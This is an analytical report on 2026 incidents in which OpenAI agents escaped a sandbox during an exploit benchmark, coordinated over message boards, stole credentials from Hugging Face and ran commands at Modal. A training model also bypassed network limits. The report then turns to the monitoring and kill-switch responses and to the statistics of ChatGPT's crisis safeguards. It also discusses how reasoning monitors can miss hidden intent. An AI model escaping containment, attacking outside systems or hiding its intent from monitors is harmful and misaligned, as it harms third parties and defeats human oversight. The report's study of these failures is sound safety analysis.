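In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. It has since tried to shorten every step between an agent's first forbidden action and its shutdown. On 20 September, its new monitoring raised an alert 12 minutes after a model in training had reached the internet, but the model kept running another two and a half hours. In November, OpenAI announced a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

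### The July incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that guard its products and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that had one. They used flaws in that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They searched there for the test's answers and came to suspect that Hugging Face held them. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

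The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, which could prevent some escapes that monitors would otherwise have to detect.

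OpenAI could probably also have kept some of its usual safeguards without spoiling the measurement, since a model told to leave other systems alone can still attack its assigned target. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several warnings.

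| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the shared service crashed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
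| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to the break-in the next day |

Containment failed first, because it depended entirely on a service that the agents could attack. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these evaluations. Detection still partly worked, because the security tools produced a usable warning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in began on 11 July. The process then failed at the step of deciding whether to intervene.

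That decision was easier to get wrong than it looks in hindsight. Agents are supposed to scan networks in a hacking test, so the on-call staff may have thought the model was doing its job too broadly. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI might have found the remaining weakness if it had first spent a day attacking the rebuilt service with no outside connection.

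### Four layers of monitoring

OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to evaluations and adding layers. Business Today describes the system, which works in this order:

1. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models examine its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigating agents read the full transcript to understand the sequence of actions, and decide whether a person needs to look.
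4. Human responders investigate and can intervene.

As in Anthropic's two-stage weapons filter, this order saves compute because the probes that check every token need little of it. The monitoring still adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. The percentage varies between workloads.

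In August, OpenAI set two time limits for responding to concerns. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern becoming apparent. If the alert is severe, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The second limit changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was false. This should prevent a repeat of that decision, but harmless runs would also stop if staff couldn't check false alarms quickly enough. If the monitors raised 48 severe alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, staff would need to spend a total of 24 hours a day on them.

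The first limit is looser than it sounds because it runs from when a monitor flags the concern, not from when the agent misbehaves. If an agent hides what it is doing, a monitor may never flag it, and the limit would never apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that earlier OpenAI research found that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. The probes may help, since they don't depend on what the model writes. The July agents are a poor test of whether the probes can catch hidden intent, because those agents wrote openly about attacking Hugging Face.

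### The replay of the July incident

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In October, after replaying the recorded activity with the expanded system, it reported that the first alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune.

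These figures depend on what counts as the escape. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after the agents first got online would have come more than three days before the breach. The shorter lead suggests that OpenAI counted from a later event. The most likely one occurred on the night of 9 July, when an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls.

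If that is right, the alert would have come almost two days after the agents first reached the internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that responders could have acted "well before our models were able to access external services". That would be true of Hugging Face but not of Modal, a cloud company where agents had been running commands inside a customer's application since the morning of 9 July.

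The replay also has the same weakness as OpenAI's earlier replay with its long-running model, because it tests a monitor on an incident that its builders had studied. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising these kinds of behaviour. The result would be fairer if OpenAI also reported how many alerts the same monitor raises on harmless evaluations, since a monitor that raised an alert every half hour, regardless of what the model was doing, would also have given a timely warning in July.

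A recording alone also could not test how people respond to an alert. Thirty hours is ample time to stop an evaluation, but people may not use it. OpenAI had two weeks after the alert of 27 June. To test the whole response, OpenAI could inject a recorded escape into the live alert system without telling the people on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the run.

### The live event of 20 September

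A real incident tested the system before the October replay appeared. OpenAI was training a model on search tasks in an environment that was supposed to offer only stored copies of web pages. The model had to identify a person from biographical clues. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a gap in the network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot through it. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's incident report, gives the times.

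| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model gets an answer from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 149 |

The whole sequence took 164 minutes, and 91 percent of that time came after a person acknowledged the alert. The software should have stopped the run automatically but didn't. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

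The explanation suggests a problem with combining automatic and human safeguards. Staff who expect a serious alert to stop the run automatically may assume the alert wasn't serious if the run continues. The August rule should have resolved the confusion, because it gave staff until 10:32 to rule out a false positive, but they missed that deadline by about two hours.

The harm seems to have been small. After its first test question, the model sent 18 more, 14 of them about its task, then reported that it couldn't reliably identify the person. In the same two and a half hours, a model looking for passwords could have done much more damage.

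The detection time also looks less impressive because OpenAI's search of its records showed that there had been similar attempts before the model succeeded on 20 September. Some of these had received a standard reply that the outside service had closed, and the monitoring sometimes treated this as evidence that the model had no internet access, although a reply from outside suggests that the request had got out. DonanımHaber adds that the sensor meant to catch unusual network lookups didn't cover this environment. The 12-minute figure is for one attempt that the monitor recognised, and an average over all attempts would have to include those it misread.

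OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume them only after confirming the repair and doing more adversarial testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not continue training the model involved and plans a new run with better alignment training. OpenAI resumed training the other models on 1 October, after 11 days, and The Insider reports that it cut them off from the internet.

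OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The two pauses add up to 25 days in about three months, more than a quarter of the time available for the affected training. A 20 percent overhead for monitoring seems acceptable by comparison, if it makes further pauses less likely or shorter.

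### The Control Room shutdown system

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may keep using a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID with the request.
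3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The engine refuses the job's next request, and the model produces nothing more for it.

The design doesn't depend on the job's own code. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI's research code is decentralised and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines have fewer, more uniform paths, so one check can cover every job.

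Output stops at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. Checking every request with Control Room would create too much traffic, so the system stores permissions for a short time. A job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room also "fails closed", so every model it covers stops if the service breaks down. An attacker therefore can't keep a model running by disabling Control Room, though a fault could halt research across the company. By November this arrangement applied to research on frontier models, and The Insider reported that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

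Stopping the model's output doesn't stop what the model has already started. The job's ordinary code can keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In July, an agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new instructions. Control Room could have cut off the agent that wrote the instructions, but someone would still have had to find and remove the program.

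The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL notes that the company has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI had also expected the shutdown that failed in September to work, which is a good reason to want such results. OpenAI could stop randomly chosen harmless jobs as drills. After 60 drills without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 5 percent; after 600, below 0.5 percent.

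### Adding up the times

With Control Room in place, the total response time is

detection + decision + shutdown

where detection runs from the misbehaviour to the alert, decision from the alert to the order to stop, and shutdown from the order to the last output. The table compares OpenAI's limits with the event of 20 September, and with the same event if staff had used the full half hour to decide and Control Room had then worked as intended.

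| Step | OpenAI's limit | 20 September | 20 September with Control Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 min from when a concern surfaces | 12 min | 12 min |
| Decision | 30 min | 152 min, including shutdown | 30 min |
| Shutdown | 35 sec | | 35 sec |
| Total | About 61 min | 164 min | About 43 min |

The human decision now takes up about 70 percent of the total in the last column. Eliminating Control Room's 35-second delay would save little more than 1 percent. OpenAI would save far more time by helping responders decide faster, for instance by having the investigating agent show them the exact action that crossed a boundary.

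Whether 43 minutes is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. A 43-minute response would have been fast enough to prevent the July break-in if the alert had come a day earlier. But according to OpenAI's timeline, agents obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and live credentials were on their message board within 26 minutes (by 05:04). A response that started at the time of the theft would have been too late to stop the agents from sharing the credentials.

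The alternative is to stop the job first and investigate afterwards. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct, H the harm that an escaped agent would do while people were deciding, and C the cost of pausing a harmless job for that long. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If only one alert in 20 is correct, H has to be more than 19 times C. This condition seems easy to meet for a possible escape to the internet, because delaying a research job by half an hour usually does little harm and the researchers can resume it. A vague sign of dishonesty in a harmless task may not meet it. The Insider reports that OpenAI's monitor can itself send stop orders to Control Room, which would remove the decision step for some alerts. Detection, which took 12 minutes in the September case, would then become the longest step.

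These totals apply only to misbehaviour that the monitoring recognises. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came 11 days after they had returned to the internet. One undetected escape like that would outweigh any time saved by a faster shutdown.

### From emergency measures to standing requirements

OpenAI introduced much of this as an emergency response and then made it a condition of doing research. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, the rule also covered all other tool use. The Tribune reported that, by the end of October, the monitoring covered all such training runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex traffic. It also covered most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking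 and some external deployments.

The August requirement already covered evaluations like ExploitGym, which the old monitors had not covered. The wider coverage also gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing problems in work that nobody considers risky, such as the September model's attempt to identify the author of a blog post.

Every research job that runs a model as an agent now also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. A job declares its safety case when it registers with Control Room, so the requirement is part of getting access to a model and no longer depends on researchers remembering a policy.

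The September incident shows how such an argument can fail. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second held on 20 September, the misread earlier attempts cast doubt on it. Neither assumption covers what happened after the escape was detected, and detection is useful only if somebody can then stop the run. A stronger safety case would state that third assumption and give the date and result of the last test of each.

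OpenAI has since narrowed the network lookups its training environments allow and added sensors for unusual ones. It has also begun testing the chain of alerts, and aims to check that its controls work the same way in every environment. These changes address both the gap the model found and the more general fault, an untested assumption.

After the July incident, OpenAI also reviewed paused workloads one at a time and let each resume only with monitoring and restricted network access. Its revised incident plan is meant to settle who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. This addresses the mistake of 7 July, when testing resumed before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that the company also won't release its next Astra model, because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its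 tasks.

### California's lawsuit and the outside assessments

California has sued OpenAI over its handling of such incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. He blamed a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how much activity they came from. A company that extends its monitoring will record more incidents even if its models behave no worse. OpenAI's own account is better evidence for the argument about priorities. The company resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a central service, and it admits that early signs should have led it to respond sooner. But it stopped valuable training twice in the following months, which a company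 concerned only with speed would probably not have done.

Critics can also reasonably ask how soon OpenAI tells the people affected. According to TechSpot, in June an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The delay of about three months is far longer than the times in the table above. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties, but sets no deadline for doing so.

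OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. ITPro describes the division of work:

| Organisation | Task |
|---|---|
| METR | Two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
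| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, to help OpenAI find faults and improve alignment |

Depending on their task, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and the monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. Outsiders usually get much less access, but can still contribute. Transluce, for example, had already reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the incident by late September.

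OpenAI says the arrangement also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and leading AI companies, so the arrangement isn't purely voluntary in spirit. OpenAI chose the assessors and controls their access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it finds. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it called them a first phase, and the reports were still to come.

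In its assessment of the monitoring, METR could answer the questions OpenAI's replay leaves open. It could stage its own escapes, of kinds the monitor's builders hadn't seen, and report how many the system caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long each step took, including the time the people on duty needed to order a stop.

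## ChatGPT and users in crisis: measuring a safeguard when the harm is rare

OpenAI can't see what happens to a person in crisis after they close ChatGPT, so it mostly has to judge its safeguards by how the chatbot replies. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that undesired replies had fallen by 65 to 80 percent.

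### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each kind of conversation and trained the model to follow them. For example, if a frightened person says aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should take the person seriously without agreeing. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI calls a reply "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with the guides, so the term covers small lapses as well as dangerous answers.

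| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in live use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on a hard test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

One person can appear in more than one column. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. At that size, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

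The last three rows all measure improvement, but their results differ widely. Failures on the hard test for psychosis and mania fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, while clinicians found a drop of only 39 percent. Different baselines explain part of the gap. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two rows compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The hard tests also favour the new model, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly.

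ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9 percent of the time. The figure seems to come from the 91 percent score on the hard suicide test. That test covers more than helplines, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that it doesn't represent average traffic.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model, because OpenAI attributes the 65 percent fall for suicide and self-harm to both the model and "additional safeguards".

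The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of verdicts. Suppose that every reply has a correct verdict, and that each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.74, so e ≈ 0.15

Random errors of this size make an improvement look smaller. If the true share of undesired replies fell from 50 to 20 percent, these clinicians would report a fall from 50 to 29 percent, a drop of 42 percent instead of 60. Their figures may therefore understate the gain. But some of their disagreements may be over questions with no correct answer, such as whether to urge a helpline on someone who has only said that life feels pointless.

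### Grader errors at low rates

OpenAI uses an automated system to find these conversations. If a share p of users truly show signs of a crisis, and the system has catch rate c and false-positive rate f, it will report a share of

cp + f(1 − p)

If 0.07 percent of a million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, that is 700 people. A system with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag 999 of the other users. Even if it caught all 700 true cases, it would flag more people wrongly than correctly. The table assumes that it catches 90 percent of the 700.

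| False-positive rate | True cases found | False cases | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.163% |
| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.073% |
| 0.001% | 630 | 10 | 0.064% |

A system that wrongly marked seven users in 10,000 would report 0.07 percent even if nobody had shown signs of a crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, compares it to testing for a rare disease, and warns that small differences in measurement can substantially change the reported figures. OpenAI didn't publish the system's error rates, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

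Grader errors also distort comparisons over time. If OpenAI halved the false-positive rate in the first row, the reported share would fall by 31 percent even if the users had not changed.

Grader errors also distort counts of undesired replies. Suppose the old model gives 1,000 undesired replies in ten million messages and the new one gives 350, a fall of 65 percent. A grader that catches them all but also wrongly marks one acceptable reply in 10,000 would count about 2,000 for the old model and 1,350 for the new one, a fall of only about a third. Errors can also exaggerate progress. If the new model has learned phrases that make the grader miss half of its undesired replies, the count will halve even though the replies are no better.

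Small samples add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes early results from A/B tests, which the company says have "wide error bars" because undesired replies are so rare and the tests were fairly small. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of messages needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference is roughly

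n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one message in 40,000 received an undesired reply, a trial would need about 1.9 million messages per group to detect a halving of that rate, and about 11 million to detect a 25% increase.

The live results sometimes contradicted the hard tests. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard test but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly worse on both, though the live result was uncertain. OpenAI released both models and kept measuring, which was reasonable because the evidence of a decline was weak. But gains from one version may not last, and replies that foster emotional reliance later became more common with GPT-5.4.

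### Replies, behaviour and deaths

All these figures measure whether a reply follows OpenAI's guides. They don't measure what the person does next, such as calling a helpline, telling a friend or continuing to plan a suicide, or whether anyone is hurt or dies. If ChatGPT answered a suicidal person exactly as the guides require, a grader would record a success even if the person ignored the advice and turned to another chatbot.

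OpenAI could measure some behaviour, such as how many people open a link to a helpline, but other signals are harder to interpret. A user who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered, lost trust in ChatGPT or died.

Deaths are even harder to link to a safeguard. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The article notes that these links don't prove the chatbot caused the deaths. More than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, and some of them would die regardless of what it told them.

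A trial could in principle separate the two. Suppose one in 1,000 people in the trial would die within a year, and a safeguard would prevent a tenth of those deaths. By the formula above, OpenAI would need to follow about 1.5 million people in each group for a year and find out which of them had died.

### From routing to Trusted Contact

OpenAI introduced several other measures around the time of the model update. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

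Routing began as a test. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout", according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. He also said that the system switches models for single messages and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month later, OpenAI listed routing among its completed improvements, but it hadn't published how many messages it had routed or whether routed users got better replies than similar users who stayed with their chosen model. Some users objected strongly to the switching. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't think to ask could easily have missed a mistaken switch.

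OpenAI released **parental controls** to all users at once on 29 September 2025, with no announced trial. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager's account gets stricter content settings. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if they see acute distress. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it considers failing to alert a parent worse. That seems right for most families, though a false alarm could seriously harm a teenager with an abusive parent. The post did not estimate how often false alarms or missed cases would occur. The controls have since become a standing part of ChatGPT.

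**Age prediction** followed on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the hours when the person is active. If the model is unsure, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which an adult can remove by verifying their age with a selfie. The rollout served as the trial, since OpenAI said it would use it to learn which signals improve accuracy. The company published no accuracy figure. The selfie verifications give it some idea of how many adults the model has misjudged, but teenagers misjudged as adults have little reason to report the error.

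Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, extends alerts to adult users. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users nominate someone for the company to notify if human reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. Reviewers aim to decide within an hour. The post reports no measured effect. In September, NPR (2026) found that a producer with a new account saw no mention of the feature, and that ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The feature can't help anyone who hasn't enrolled, so enrolment may well be the main limit on its effect.

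**Safety summaries**, announced a week later, are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe replies by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting scores, so the 39 percent could mean a rise from 50 to about 70 percent or from 70 to 97 percent. In ordinary chats, it found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some notes about a person's state of mind may be false.

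### ChatGPT for Teens and an outside test

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined many of its protections for minors in ChatGPT for Teens. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that users enter this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system classifies them as under 18. The teen version adds parental alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI has also begun to include tests for under-18s in its system cards.

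The nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* gives some of the results. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33 percent of these before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. References to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent.

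If the testers sent each prompt once to each version, the number of replies that included hotline numbers fell from about 66 to 46. The 95 percent interval for the decline runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points, so some decline is likely but its size is uncertain. The test measured only the replies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), clinical reviewers considered much of the crisis advice sound.

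The alerts to parents did worse, although press accounts differ on how many were sent. Engadget reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on a dozen linked accounts for up to an hour and that no parent account received an alert. The Los Angeles Times mentions "only a handful" of alerts. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. It told Engadget that activation can take a few hours after a parent links an account and a technical fault may also have delayed messages.

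That could explain the missing alerts, though it would also mean families don't have this protection in the first hours. It doesn't explain the drop in hotline numbers, which shouldn't depend on whether a parent's account is linked. Either side could settle the dispute about alerts by repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier.

A California law known as Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed, will make some of these protections compulsory from July 2027. It sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance.

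### Control groups and staggered introduction

The clearest evidence would come from randomly choosing which people in crisis get a safeguard and which don't. But someone in the control group might die because the safeguard was withheld, and people in acute distress can't easily give informed consent.

Medical researchers, who face the same difficulty, generally accept a control group only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition known as equipoise. They normally give that group the best established treatment. By this standard, OpenAI couldn't justify withholding helpline numbers, but it could compare two ways of offering them. Parental alerts are a harder case because they may bring help sooner or teach teenagers to hide their distress. If experts don't know which, imposing alerts on everyone without a trial is also risky.

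Demanding strong evidence can needlessly delay a measure that is easy to introduce and reverse. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how OpenAI's safety researchers, after a study of heavy users, suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months. A break reminder can do little harm, so OpenAI could have introduced it and gathered better evidence afterwards.

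A company can also introduce a measure region by region in random order, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial. Every region eventually gets the measure, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

| Regions | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

Suppose that 10 percent of users in distress open a helpline link in month 1 in every group. In month 2, the share rises to 15 percent in group A and 12 percent in groups B and C. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the measure with five points. But the other groups rose by two points without it, perhaps because of a news story, so the better estimate is

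(15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3 points

Chance differences between regions can hide an effect this small, so the trial would need many regions. OpenAI introduced age prediction later in the European Union than elsewhere for regulatory reasons. Because the order wasn't random, any difference in outcomes could come from the measure or from other differences between the EU and elsewhere.

The ethical case for this design depends on why people have to wait. If OpenAI had only enough trained reviewers to cover a few regions, some people would have to wait anyway, and a random order would be a fair way to choose who waits. If the measure were ready for everyone, OpenAI would be deliberately withholding it from the people who had to wait.

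Two other designs avoid that problem. OpenAI could invite a random half of users to set up a Trusted Contact. Nobody would lose anything, because many users currently get no invitation. It could also compare messages that scored just above the router's threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only one goes to the reasoning model. This would show whether routing helps in borderline cases, but not whether it helps in the most severe ones.

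### The demand for before-and-after figures

Deepfake Watch quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, complaining that the company had published the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months". When OpenAI was preparing to allow erotica on ChatGPT, Adler doubted that it had fixed the mental health problems. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* quotes him challenging the company to "Prove it." For the teenage version, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists missing figures, including how many accounts are linked, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send them.

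OpenAI warned in October 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing. Since then it has mostly published further test results. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI claims that newer models followed its policies in about 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test that it developed with more than 80 licensed experts and that outsiders can run themselves (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

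Independent work supports the claim that newer models reply better. Digital Trends cites a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce research with a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Adler asked about rates in actual use, which these studies can't establish.

OpenAI's warning about comparability is fair, but the company could largely solve the problem by running the old and new versions of a grader on the same sample of conversations whenever it changes one, and publishing both results. If the old grader gave 0.15 percent and the new one 0.12 percent, readers would know that a fall of that size came from the grader. OpenAI already published comparable rates for successive models in its study of simulated deployments. A similar series on suicidal planning and psychosis would still not show why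 a rate rose, since more people already in distress might be turning to ChatGPT. The rate of undesired replies in those conversations would be better evidence of how well the safeguard works, but OpenAI has published only the percentage by which that rate fell.

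## Failures too rare for a trial to show

The crises that OpenAI tries to detect appear in a tiny share of ChatGPT's messages, but ChatGPT handles so many messages that they occur every day. Some failures are so rare that a trial can end before the first one happens.

Suppose that a failure occurs once in a million uses, and a company wants to show that a new safeguard halves the rate. It runs an A/B test with n cases in each group. Let p₁ be the failure rate without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. For rare events, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is about √[(p₁ + p₂)/n]. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. For an 80 percent chance of that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

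p₁ − p₂ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(p₁ + p₂)/n]

Solving for n gives the formula used earlier for ChatGPT's undesired replies:

n = 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.0000015 / 0.0000005² ≈ 47 million

In a test of that size, about 47 failures would occur without the safeguard and about 24 with it. These counts stay the same however rare the failure is, because a failure that is ten times as rare needs ten times as many test cases. The company can therefore show that the safeguard halves the failure rate only by letting about 70 failures happen, which is tolerable if each failure is a garbled reply but not if each is a death.

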